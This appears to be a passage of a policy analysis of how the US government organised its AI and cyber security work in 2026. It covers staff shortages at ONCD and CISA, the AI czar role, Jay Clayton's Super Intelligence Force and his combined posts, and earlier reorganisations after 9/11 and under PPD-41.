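Companies can choose which officials to approach. Musk and Zuckerberg went to Trump, Amazon went to Bessent, and Anthropic got a hearing from Bessent and Wiles when the Pentagon was hostile. Large companies can keep trying until they find a sympathetic official, while a small developer may not know anyone to call. Officials also risk hearing only one side. A published procedure could have given Anthropic a chance to answer Amazon's complaint before Commerce acted.

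Frazier and Rozenshtein object more broadly to this way of governing. They wrote in late May, when the order seemed to have been abandoned, that without a settled process the government would get access to models through back channels and on terms that varied by case. Large companies might hesitate to use the newest models if nobody could tell them how risky the models were. When a serious threat came, the White House would have to improvise under pressure and would probably overreach. They concluded that stability would have to come from Congress.

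Less than three weeks later, Lutnick's private letter to Anthropic looked a lot like the improvisation they had predicted. Trump had signed the order by then, but the framework it called for did not exist yet, so the order made little difference. The drawback of their remedy is that Congress is slow, and a statute written in May for hacking models might have fitted the next problem badly. Still, a law could at least have specified which official companies should call.

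Informal authority is also hard to hand over, because a new chief of staff or cyber director has to earn the trust that made the last one useful. A new commerce secretary, by contrast, gets the department's export control powers on the first day. After Wiles and Cairncross had both left, The Information described the White House as trying to fill a "void" on AI and cyber policy.

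## What small staffs and turnover do to a lead role

Wiles and Cairncross were the most senior officials to leave, but the White House had already been losing AI specialists for months. On June 6, the day after Trump signed NSPM-11, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, announced that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason, according to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, was also planning to leave.

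The explanation that offices lose the lead because they are short of staff fits ONCD well but Treasury badly, since Treasury had only just started working on AI security when it took a leading role.

### How many people each office has

| Body | Latest staff | Budget | Change since January 2025 | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONCD | 85 budgeted positions; "a few dozen" people in June | About $17 million proposed for fiscal 2027, roughly $3 million less than before | Budgeted positions unchanged; reportedly fewer people | Acting: Jay Clayton |
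| CAISI | Not public | About $10 million a year | Not public | Acting in early November: Arvind Raman, NIST's director |
| CISA | About 2,200 in June | Cut of up to $707 million proposed for fiscal 2027 | Down by about a third | Acting: Nick Andersen; nominee before the Senate |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Not public | Not public | Not public; the NSA as a whole avoided steep cuts | The NSA's director, Gen. Joshua Rudd, is not acting |
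| Treasury's AI and financial cybersecurity offices | Not public | Not public; no specific request for the clearinghouse | Not public; the AI office dates from 2025 | Secretary Bessent is confirmed; Chief AI Officer Paras Malik runs the AI office |

Even the known figures are rough. CyberScoop's *Trump budget boss Russell Vought open to re-staffing CISA* (2026) puts CISA at around 3,400 people at the end of the Biden administration. MeriTalk gives about 3,300 for January 2025 and 2,389 for the latest official count. Andersen told Congress in March that more people had left since, according to MeriTalk. The lower number in the table comes from Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* (2026).

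The president's budget listed 85 positions for ONCD in 2026, according to Defense One, and 85 again in 2027, according to *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026). Horizon's "few dozen staff" is imprecise, but it suggests that many of those positions were empty. Horizon also found little public information about which Treasury offices would do the AI work or how much they could take on.

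### What goes wrong in a small office

A small office can lose much of its knowledge of AI when one specialist leaves. Krishnan had helped arrange early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. CAISI's testing agreements with those companies remained in force after he left, but his contacts there were harder to hand over.

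Axios wrote that Lind's departure would further deplete the administration's technical expertise. ONCD was probably more vulnerable to such losses than most offices, because Cairncross had told senators that he lacked a "technical background in cyber" and so relied heavily on people who had one. By June, several of ONCD's other AI specialists had left within a few weeks. CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025 and nobody replaced her, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). None of these accounts identifies work that stopped as a result, so the damage is plausible but hard to measure.

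A small office also struggles to staff several meetings at once. Under EO 14409, other agencies had to consult the cyber director, or work through him, on six tasks, all due within 60 days. NSPM-11 gave him two more documents to review by the fall. ONCD was also overseeing the administration's national cyber strategy, and from mid-June Cairncross was holding technical meetings about Anthropic. A large department can assign different people to each of these. If ONCD has only one person who understands model testing, and two drafting sessions on testing overlap, it will end up commenting on one of the texts after others have settled it.

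Nobody has reported that ONCD missed a meeting for this reason, but CISA's difficulty is better documented. Andersen took part in the early calls about Mythos, but an unnamed source told Axios that he had little influence on what followed. Michael Daniel, cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, said that CISA would normally explain to policymakers how threats were changing and how companies were responding, but that it no longer had "the bench strength" to do so. An industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". The draft order that followed those weeks put Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse, with CISA as one of the helpers.

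The evidence from the June order is mixed on whether short-staffed agencies miss their deadlines. CISA had lost about a third of its staff but issued its patching directive three weeks early, while the Treasury-led clearinghouse was 12 days late.

A better example is a 2022 law that requires infrastructure operators to report serious cyberattacks to CISA once the agency has written detailed rules. The rules were due in October 2025, but CISA was still finalizing them in September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Staff losses are one likely cause, and another is that companies thought the draft covered far too many of them. A few experienced people can quickly write a directive to civilian agencies, but a regulation for a huge number of private organizations takes much more work.

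The last problem is that the government depends on companies for technical facts. Some of this is unavoidable, because a developer always has its new model before the government does. Officials first learned from Anthropic what Mythos could do, and CISA did not get early access to the model, although other agencies did.

The same problem came up in June, when Commerce restricted Anthropic's next models. Commerce testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation. If so, the government had to do that evaluation within three days of the models' launch and, as the Brennan Center pointed out, before the new classified testing process could have started. An agency without enough testers would have had to rely on the claims of either Anthropic or the company that had reported the weaknesses. More staff would have made it easier to check both companies' claims, though it would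 not have got the government the models any sooner.

Companies also depend on the agencies. An industry source told Axios that after CISA's cuts, outsiders found it harder to know whom to tell about threats. Cybersecurity Dive reported that travel restrictions and turnover had also damaged the agency's relationships with companies and other parts of government.

### CISA's search for a director

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. Bridget Bean, Madhu Gottumukkala and Andersen have led it in turn as acting directors. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in April 2026 after his nomination stalled in the Senate for months.

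Andersen, who took over in February, has been popular with members of both parties and industry. But federal law generally limits an acting official to 210 days, and his time was nearly up by early November, according to *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026). Naming a nominee would pause the count. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Starks that a confirmed director would also help CISA win interagency arguments. He doubted the agency would get one soon, because nobody at the White House wanted "to say the four-letter 'CISA' to the president".

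Trump's dislike of the agency goes back to 2020, when its director, Chris Krebs, vouched for the security of the election that Trump lost. Even so, later in November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir.

At the November 19 hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked LoSapio whether he supported cutting 1,000 people and $385 million from CISA. He said he could not comment because he was not inside the agency, according to *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (Gooding, 2026). *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026) reports that he promised to study the gaps and ask for more resources if his analysis called for them, but did not accept that more money necessarily meant more security.

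His other answers may have hurt his chances more. He would not say who had won the 2020 election, and he denied that there had been an attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on the nomination. A hold is a senator's warning that he or she will not let the Senate skip its slower procedures. It uses up time but does not defeat a nominee, and Republicans have only until January, when Democrats take control of the chamber.

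The vacancy affects hiring too. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House hearing in June that CISA needed about 600 new people but could not start hiring them in earnest until the Senate confirmed a director, The Record reported. CISA began hiring without a director that month, setting out to fill 329 jobs, with about 180 offers due by the end of June, according to MeriTalk. By September, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). In late November, the agency had roughly 400 candidates in hiring or clearance and planned to add at least 600 more (Sabin, 2026, *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era*).

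Most of these figures are for offers and candidates, so they don't show how many people have started work. If all 400 joined and nobody else left, CISA would have about 2,600 employees, still roughly 800 fewer than under Biden. Mullin expected rebuilding to take at least a year. Some former employees think the way the administration treated their colleagues will discourage applicants.

The president's fiscal 2027 budget proposed eliminating hundreds more CISA positions, 766 by Axios's count and nearly 900 by MeriTalk's. Budget director Russell Vought told Congress on June 30 that he was open to Mullin's plan but had not received a formal request for more staff. For much of the summer, CISA was recruiting while the White House's published budget still called for a smaller agency.

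### Borrowing experts

In both June directives, Trump told the Office of Personnel Management to look outside the government for help. Under EO 14409, the office had to expand cybersecurity hiring through Tech Force, a program launched in 2025 that places technologists in agencies for a limited time. Tech Force originally aimed for about 1,000 people in its first group. Under NSPM-11, the office had until October 3 to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve," a pool of vetted experts whom agencies could call on as needed.

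A reserve would help in an emergency, such as having to work out within a week what a new model can do. It would help less with the routine drafting that determines which agency gets which job, because that work requires people who know the other agencies and attend every meeting.

In June, Horizon launched a private version, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, to move experienced people into federal offices quickly. This gave Horizon a reason to stress the staff shortage, but critics and officials who aren't recruiting for a program also describe one. There seem to be no public figures on how many AI security jobs any of these programs has filled.

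Borrowing from another agency is usually faster, but it leaves a gap there. In June CISA's head of infrastructure security moved to ONCD, and CISA had to reshuffle its leaders (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD*). The administration's plan in the fall to bring three senior CAISI officials into the White House would leave a similar gap at CAISI, which had already lost its director in July. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) noted that nobody had given a reason for the director's departure.

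The main objection to outside experts is that many of them come from the companies the government has to judge. Suppose an engineer on leave from a developer joins the team that sets the threshold for covered models. She would know what her employer's next model can do, and she might know that a slightly higher threshold would exclude it. Federal conflict-of-interest law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, or those of a company they have arranged to join. If applied strictly, the law would keep her from working on the models she understands best. It also does not apply to an official who only hopes to work for a developer later.

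Private fellowships also raise the question of who pays the fellows. Politico reported in 2023 that Horizon's fellows working on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies were funded largely by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon answered that it did not direct its fellows' work, which may well be true. But an office with two AI specialists, one of them on a fellowship, has few people who could notice biased advice.

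### Does a small staff cost an office the lead?

ONCD and CISA are the best evidence that it does. Both were short of people, and both lost ground to Treasury in the spring.

The other cases fit poorly. The DNI's office had about 2,000 employees at the start of Trump's second term and lost about 200 in the weeks after June 1, 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Trump still put its director in charge of coordinating AI policy in October. Wiles directed the departments' AI work for eight months from an office that mainly runs the White House. The NSA has some of the government's best technical staff and was given the authority to decide which models are covered, but it never had the lead on AI security as a whole.

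The timing also fits the theory poorly. ONCD had 85 budgeted positions when the White House chose Cairncross to handle the response to Mythos, and the same number when Treasury overtook him. A few specialists left around then, and in an office that size their departures may matter more than the total number of positions. But officials were already complaining about Cairncross's pace in May, before Lind's plans became public.

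At CISA, the cuts and the smaller role probably had the same cause. Trump associates the agency with Krebs and the 2020 election, according to a source familiar with his thinking, and Axios traces both the cuts and the reduced role to his frustration with it. Even a fully staffed CISA might have been left out. By October it had hundreds of recruits on the way, but it was absent from the task force that Trump had just announced, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. One would expect that absence if Trump's attitude mattered more than headcount, though the recruits had hardly had time to make a difference.

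Frazier reaches a similar view of ONCD, drawing on John Costello and Montgomery, who warned when Congress created the office that its director would have few independent powers and would depend on being close to the president. Frazier still recommends giving ONCD more money for experts, partly to make up for Cairncross's lack of a technical background. More experts would have improved the office's advice, but it is harder to see how they would have made Trump or Bessent take it. Bessent came from finance, and his own lack of a technical background in cybersecurity did not hold him back.

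What remains of the explanation depends on what the lead office is trying to do. Calling bank executives to a meeting takes very few people, and Lutnick's export control letter can't have needed many either. A few dozen staff at ONCD could manage even the drafting of EO 14409. But testing models and sorting thousands of reported flaws require people to do the work every day.

Treasury could take the lead on the clearinghouse without a large AI staff because CISA and its contractors already had the analysts and the platform for handling reports. But this didn't solve the staffing problem. If CISA can't hire and keep enough analysts, reports will pile up at the clearinghouse, which Bessent is responsible for.

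## AI czars and the Super Intelligence Force

A president can appoint a czar in a day, while rebuilding an agency takes years. The word "czar" has no legal meaning. Political scientists generally use it for a White House official who coordinates policy on one large problem, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* (2014). Reporters use it more loosely, including for Senate-confirmed officials in ordinary posts.

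Like the national cyber director, a czar can call meetings but usually cannot order a department to do anything, so the job depends mainly on the president's backing. Franklin Roosevelt's 1939 executive order setting up the modern White House staff stated that his new assistants had no authority over anyone in any department.

### What czars can achieve

Richard Nixon named the first drug czar in 1971, and reporters attached the label to more than 30 officials under George W. Bush, according to Nextgov's *That Time the Federal Government Was Ruled By Czars* (2023). *Czars in the White House* (Vaughn and Villalobos, 2015) describes czar appointments as a way for presidents to cope with partisan deadlock and the complexity of the government itself. Presidents also want to show the public that they are taking a problem seriously, as Brookings' *Why an Ebola Czar Might Be Just What the Doctor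 Ordered* points out.

*The Policy Czar Debate* (Vaughn and Villalobos, 2012) found about as many failures as successes among Barack Obama's czars. It concluded that the drawbacks had outweighed the benefits, partly because so many people in Congress and the departments had come to resent czars. One scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service is harsher, arguing that czars blur lines of authority and demoralize the officials who still have legal responsibility.

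Nixon's two energy czars faced the same problem within months of each other. John Love struggled to get Nixon's attention and resigned in December 1973. His replacement, William Simon, had Nixon's open support and a new law that let the government allocate fuel. Brookings rates Simon as the more effective of the two. Nixon's support might not have been enough without Simon's power to decide which regions got fuel.

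A narrow task helps a czar too. Bill Clinton's "Y2K czar", John Koskinen, had to get computers ready for one date, and his job ended after it. Matthew Dickinson, a scholar of the presidency, thinks the best czars have coordinated the specialists and stayed out of policymaking, according to The Press Democrat's *Ebola czar has 2 jobs, 1 big problem*. Coordinating without making policy is harder in AI security, where the departments disagree about what the policy should be.

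### David Sacks, part-time czar

Trump named David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his AI and crypto czar in December 2024. Sacks served as a special government employee, a temporary or part-time position that the law limits to 130 days of work in any 365. The status let him stay at his investment firm, Craft Ventures, but he needed ethics waivers because he still had financial interests in technology companies. In 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats asked whether he had stayed within the 130-day limit.

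Sacks did not run an agency and had no legal powers, so his main successes depended on people who did. He helped write the AI action plan, but the departments had to carry it out. He promoted a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, and Congress passed it in July 2025. He also argued for selling more American chips abroad, but Commerce had to change the export rules. Trump agreed with him on all of this, which made his job much easier.

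In the spring of 2026 Sacks gave up the post and became a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of mostly outside experts and executives. He still had access to Trump, and in May he helped delay EO 14409. But getting departments to agree was no longer his job. Wiles, the chief of staff, did much of that work until October, alongside her other duties.

A part-time czar would have been poorly suited to the summer's workload. By September, senior officials were meeting about AI almost daily, and at that rate someone limited to 130 days a year would have used them up in about six months.

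### What led to the Super Intelligence Force

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios. Trump rejected it. He had already called the growing worries about AI a hoax, according to TMZ's *President Donald Trump Reveals Super Intelligence Force Staff* (2026), but on September 19 he said he would create an AI force.

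Ten days later Trump hosted the industry at the White House. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attended a lunch that day, among others, according to a photo caption in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Trump said the executives had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The accord relies on the companies' own internal reviews and safeguards.

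Trump formally announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on October 4. The timing suggests that he meant the accord and the task force as his answer to people who wanted a slowdown, since both let him respond to their concerns without limiting what companies could build.

### What Trump asked the Force to do

In a post quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), Trump gave the Force the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead in AI. In the same sentence, he promised to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives, but did not mention security. He also wanted the Force to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

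Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the Force had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to determine what the federal government is responsible for, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027. The Force also aims to prevent excessive regulation, according to the headline of an AFP story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

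Deciding who is responsible for what could be the most important part of the report, because neither June directive settled it. The Force could recommend, for example, which agency a developer should call first. But Trump would have to adopt the recommendation, and Congress would have to change the law if it involved moving a power set by statute.

The Force is small. The Associated Press named three members besides Clayton, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) added Vance and Bessent.

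| Member | Main job | What he could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, leader | Director of national intelligence | Intelligence on foreign AI |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Power to sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices |
| Emil Michael | Undersecretary of defense and the Pentagon's chief technology officer | Influence over what the military buys |
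| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Hiring programs for technical specialists |
| JD Vance | Vice president | Access to the president |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | The clearinghouse, and contacts with banks |

The Force has no legal powers of its own, and Trump could not have given it any through a post or an order. It cannot license a model, block a release, fine a company or make a department spend money. Only an official with statutory authority can take such steps.

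The members seem to understand this. They formally adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). A few days later, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force was concentrating on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly.

That focus is why Ferguson's place on the Force could matter. The accord is voluntary, but his agency, the FTC, can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. If a company told customers that it reviewed every model before release and then skipped a review, the FTC might have a case. Vague promises would be much harder to enforce, and the FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them.

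### Why Clayton

Clayton was new to AI policy. After Tulsi Gabbard resigned as director of national intelligence, Trump first picked Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting director, a choice that angered members of both parties. He then nominated Clayton for the permanent post on June 11 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Makes Official Nomination for Director of National Intelligence*). The Senate confirmed Clayton in late July, and he was sworn in on August 3.

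Clayton's background is in law and markets. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and was later the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). Brookings recommends that a czar have both administrative experience and knowledge of the subject. Clayton has plenty of administrative experience but, judging by his career, much less knowledge of AI. Sacks knew the industry well but had never run a government agency.

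Trump had ruled out Bessent because he did not want to move him from Treasury. But Clayton kept his intelligence post when he took the new one, and Bessent could presumably have kept Treasury in the same way. Clayton's more likely advantage is that he joined the administration's senior ranks in August, after the worst of the spring disputes. The Force has to "reconcile fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*), and Bessent led one of them.

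The people Clayton has to reconcile include two fellow Force members, Michael and Bessent. Michael wrote the memo that justified calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, while Bessent reopened talks with the company in April. In eight months, Wiles did not manage to get the two to agree on how the government should treat Anthropic.

Early opinions of Clayton were mostly positive. Two weeks after his appointment, before he had settled any major dispute in public, one person told Semafor that he was "hyper-competent and a problem-solver with good instincts".

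### Who was left out

CISA is the most surprising absence from the Force. Trump told the Force to work with the operators of critical infrastructure, which is the job Congress gave CISA, and in June he had made the agency a joint lead on testing models. Geller saw both expertise and partnerships as challenges for the Force. Without CISA, its members will have to rebuild some of these relationships or rely on Treasury's contacts, which are mainly in finance.

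The Associated Press also named nobody from Commerce, ONCD, the Office of Science and Technology Policy or the Energy Department, although its list may be incomplete. Lutnick, who attended the September lunch, controls the strongest legal tool used on a frontier model in 2026, so a task force relying on current law would have good reason to include him. Cairncross was still national cyber director in October, and EO 14409 required other agencies to consult him on most of the order's tasks.

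Biden's AI council probably had too many members to settle anything in a meeting, but almost every department that had to carry out a decision had a seat. Clayton's group can meet and decide quickly, but it then has to persuade agencies that were not at the meeting.

### A third job in November

Cairncross left on November 19. For about three days, reports said that his chosen successor, Kirsten Davies, was filling in as acting director. Then *DNI Jay Clayton to double as acting cyber chief* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that Clayton would fill in instead while Davies waits for Senate confirmation. It cited a White House official who said that strong support for Davies had convinced Trump to nominate her for the permanent job rather than keep her as acting director.

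The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 generally bars a nominee for a post from filling it temporarily, unless the nominee was already its first deputy. Once Trump decided to nominate Davies, he therefore needed someone else to fill the post temporarily, and the same law lets him use an official whom the Senate has confirmed to another post. Davies works in the office as a senior adviser in the meantime.

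Davies has a stronger technical background than Cairncross or Clayton. She runs the Pentagon's information technology and cybersecurity strategy and has held senior roles at Unilever, Estée Lauder, Siemens and other companies. A former CISA official told Sabin that Davies was "trusted" and could speak well about cybersecurity, which the administration had struggled to do during the outages.

By then Clayton had become the administration's public voice on the subject. He told a House committee on November 18 that the outages seemed to have unrelated technical causes. That Sunday he warned on three television programs that Americans should expect more interruptions as agencies and businesses modernize their systems. He declined to discuss reported cyberattacks on the FBI and the Agriculture Department.

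Clayton kept his influence when Stephen Miller replaced Wiles as chief of staff, even though the Force was originally meant to report to Trump and Wiles. Miller's arrival helped end Cairncross's career at the White House, but Clayton got a third job within weeks.

### What changes when Democrats control the Senate

If the Senate has not voted on Davies when the current session ends in early January, the nomination goes back to the president under Senate rules unless all senators agree to keep it. Trump would then have to resubmit it to a Democratic Senate.

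The gap between Cairncross's departure and the new Senate is just over six weeks, including Thanksgiving and Christmas. Recent experience suggests that this is a short time for a confirmation. Clayton's own took about seven weeks from the announcement, even though both parties wanted the vacancy filled, and Cairncross waited nearly six months. Clayton was still filling in at the start of December.

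Democrats might confirm Davies anyway. Many complained that Cairncross lacked technical experience, which Davies has. They might also use her hearing to ask for material the White House has refused to release, such as the voluntary framework. But any delay would keep Clayton in the job, an arrangement that worries critics. The 210-day limit on acting officials would let him stay until about mid-June 2027, and longer while the Senate is considering a nominee.

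The Force's report is due about a month after Democrats become committee chairs, which will let them call hearings and issue subpoenas. They could question Clayton about the report, but he might refuse to describe his advice to Trump.

### One person in three posts

The best argument for combining the posts is that Clayton can settle disputes that nobody could settle in June. For example, EO 14409 requires the NSA's director to consult the national cyber director before deciding which models are covered. Clayton, who oversees the NSA's intelligence work, is now also the official its director must consult, and can quickly settle disagreements between the two offices' staffs.

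Clayton also has access to the intelligence, so he will be among the first to know if a foreign government steals a model. He can then coordinate a response between the cyber office and the Force without waiting for another agency to clear a briefing. A White House official told Axios that Clayton had already worked closely with ONCD, the National Security Council and the NSA as AI czar. This makes him a more natural stand-in than an official who would have to build those relationships first.

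Trump's order required the consultation so that a second office would review the NSA's decision. That review is worth less when Clayton is on both sides of the consultation, as in this example. A former CISA official told Sabin that the change could concentrate more authority in the White House.

The simplest objection is overload. When Obama named Ron Klain as Ebola czar in 2014, a White House official explained that the existing advisers had done well but had other national security work, so the response needed "additional bandwidth" (Fortune's *Obama appoints Ron Klain as Ebola czar* (2014)). Trump instead gave the extra work to someone who already oversaw the intelligence agencies. This arrangement can work for a while. Simon ran the energy office in 1973 and 1974 while he was still deputy treasury secretary, but he had one crisis to manage and a large staff. The DNI's office, by contrast,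 has been shrinking, and ONCD is short of people.

Critics also object to having an intelligence chief lead a largely civilian matter. Clayton now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The 2004 law that created his post keeps the DNI out of the Executive Office of the President, partly to put some distance between the person assessing threats and the people making policy. ONCD, however, is in the Executive Office. The law also bars the DNI from running the CIA or another intelligence agency at the same time. The appointment does not break that rule because ONCD is not an intelligence agency.

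The distance between intelligence and policy would matter if, for example, Clayton's analysts concluded that Chinese developers are further behind than the White House has been saying. That finding would weaken the case for avoiding regulation, one of the Force's reported aims. Clayton would have to give Trump an honest assessment and then lead a policy discussion in which it was unwelcome. He may well do so, but his analysts would know that a different finding would make his policy job easier.

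Trust is another problem. Trump wants the Force to hear from consumers and religious groups, some of whom worry about AI and surveillance. They might speak less freely to the head of the intelligence agencies than to a civilian department. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, supports the task force in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations and thinks the government should lead in identifying new AI threats. He also argues that public trust requires working with people outside the industry as well as those in it.

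Congress can question Clayton more easily than it could question Sacks, because Clayton holds a Senate-confirmed post and testifies regularly. But the Senate confirmed him to oversee intelligence, and senators had no chance to ask how he would run AI policy or the cyber office. This resembles a pattern described by the political scientists Mitchel Sollenberger and Mark Rozell. According to Law & Liberty's *All the President's Czars*, they define czars as unconfirmed officials who make final decisions, but they also include confirmed officers whom a president gives duties that are not in statute. They argue that presidents then use executive privilege to keep those extra duties from Congress.

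Congress would also find it hard to abolish the arrangement by defunding it. Congress defunded several of Obama's czars through spending laws passed in 2011 and 2014, which barred the government from paying for four named White House positions. But Clayton is already paid as DNI, so there is no separate salary to cut.

In the administration's main reply, a senior official told Axios that the cyber post is temporary and overlaps with Clayton's other two jobs. White House spokesperson Liz Huston said the president had made cybersecurity a top priority and was taking a "whole-of-government approach". But a former senior cyber official told Sabin that constant turnover had left the country with no cyber leadership team.

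The reply is fairly convincing for the cyber post, since somebody had to fill it and Clayton knew the work. It does not address the more lasting combination of overseeing the intelligence agencies and coordinating AI policy. Clayton's authority to settle disputes between Treasury, Commerce and the Pentagon comes from Trump's support, and being DNI adds little to it. A full-time czar with the same support could do that work without the conflict between assessing threats and making policy, but would start with a smaller staff and need someone else's briefings.

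## Earlier reorganizations after shocks, and the case for one lead agency

Trump added two jobs to Clayton's post as DNI without a vote in Congress, and a later president could separate them just as easily. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush also asked one trusted person in the White House to coordinate everyone else. Just over a year later, Congress created a department to do the job. A series of cybersecurity reorganizations between 2016 and 2021 ended with a small office that Congress wrote into law. These two histories are the closest thing to evidence on whether AI security should have one lead agency.

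### From a White House office to a department

In the late 1990s, a national coordinator for security, infrastructure and counterterrorism worked with the budget director to check that agencies' programs met the president's aims, according to RAND's *Organizing for Homeland Security*. On October 8, 2001, Bush created a larger successor, the Office of Homeland Security, by executive order and put Tom Ridge, until then governor of Pennsylvania, in charge. Ridge had to coordinate a national strategy against terrorism across dozens of agencies that did not have to obey him.

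The White House argued that Ridge's access to Bush gave him all the authority he needed. Its spokespeople said the two met three or more times a day, according to the Wilson Center. They also thought that keeping Ridge out of Congress's reach would let him act faster. Otherwise, budget director Mitch Daniels said, the war on terrorism would be run "by a committee of 535 people".

Despite his access to the president, Ridge lost his arguments with the departments. In late 2001 he suggested merging the agencies that police the border, but the idea stalled when the departments that would have lost staff objected. The following spring he declined to testify formally to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which annoyed senators of both parties while the White House was asking them for money. Senator Joseph Lieberman's bill to create a homeland security department was gaining support. Bush had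 opposed such a department for months, but he proposed one on June 6, 2002.

*Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) attributes part of this reversal to Bush's wish not to lose a major legislative fight. Because that does not explain why his plan went far beyond every other proposal, the paper argues that he also wanted to advance domestic priorities unrelated to terrorism. The plan moved many agencies into the new department and gave them security duties without additional budgets, so they had to divert staff and money from their older work.

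As evidence, Cohen and colleagues point to the promise that the merger would cost nothing extra, and to the White House's willingness to consider including even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Some of Bush's own aides had warned that such a large merger carried security risks. Cohen and colleagues leave open how far Bush and his advisers meant to weaken the agencies' older work. A more innocent explanation is that promising no new spending made the bill easier to pass, though the agencies would have faced the same budget squeeze either way.

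Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on November 25, 2002, creating the Department of Homeland Security. The department took in 22 agencies and nearly a quarter of a million employees, from Treasury's Customs Service to an animal disease laboratory at Agriculture. Perrow (2006), in *The Disaster after 9/11*, notes that the last major effort of this kind, Jimmy Carter's creation of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), had been small. Probably few officials in 2002 had experience with anything comparable.

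The Coast Guard became the largest bureau in the Department of Homeland Security. A bipartisan group of legislators had tried to keep it out because they feared its environmental and safety work would suffer. Congress included it, but wrote into the act that its ability to do that work should stay intact. New missions and shifting budgets still put pressure on that work, according to Cuéllar in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*.

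FEMA had been independent before the merger, which put extra layers of bureaucracy and overlapping oversight above it, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group. The government responded badly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and a year later Congress gave FEMA back some of its preparedness work and limited the secretary's power to take its functions away. State and city officials also made serious mistakes during Katrina, so the merger explains only part of the failure.

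Congress did not reorganize itself to match the new Department of Homeland Security. In 2004 the commission investigating the September 11 attacks counted 88 committees and subcommittees that called the department's leaders to appear, and recommended consolidating them. Some 20 years after the department's creation, Welder and Kwon wrote in *There's just one Department of Homeland Security* that this was the commission's only major recommendation still unimplemented.

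The department has survived, but Ridge's office did not, at least in its original role. Congress created CISA in 2018 from one of the department's divisions. But the merger hurt agencies in the first few years, and benefits like CISA took much longer to arrive.

### Cybersecurity: divided by function, then coordinated by statute

President Obama signed PPD-41, a directive on responding to cyberattacks, in July 2016. It merged nothing and named no overall lead. It divided the response by function:

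- The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, leads "threat response", which means investigating the attack and finding out who did it.
- Homeland Security leads "asset response", which means helping the victim repair its systems and finding others at risk.
- The DNI's office leads intelligence support.

The victim keeps running its own systems. In a significant incident, the three leads work together in a temporary group, which the department responsible for the affected sector can join. Under PPD-41, whichever agency first hears of an incident must also alert the others, so a hospital under attack does not have to work out which one to call.

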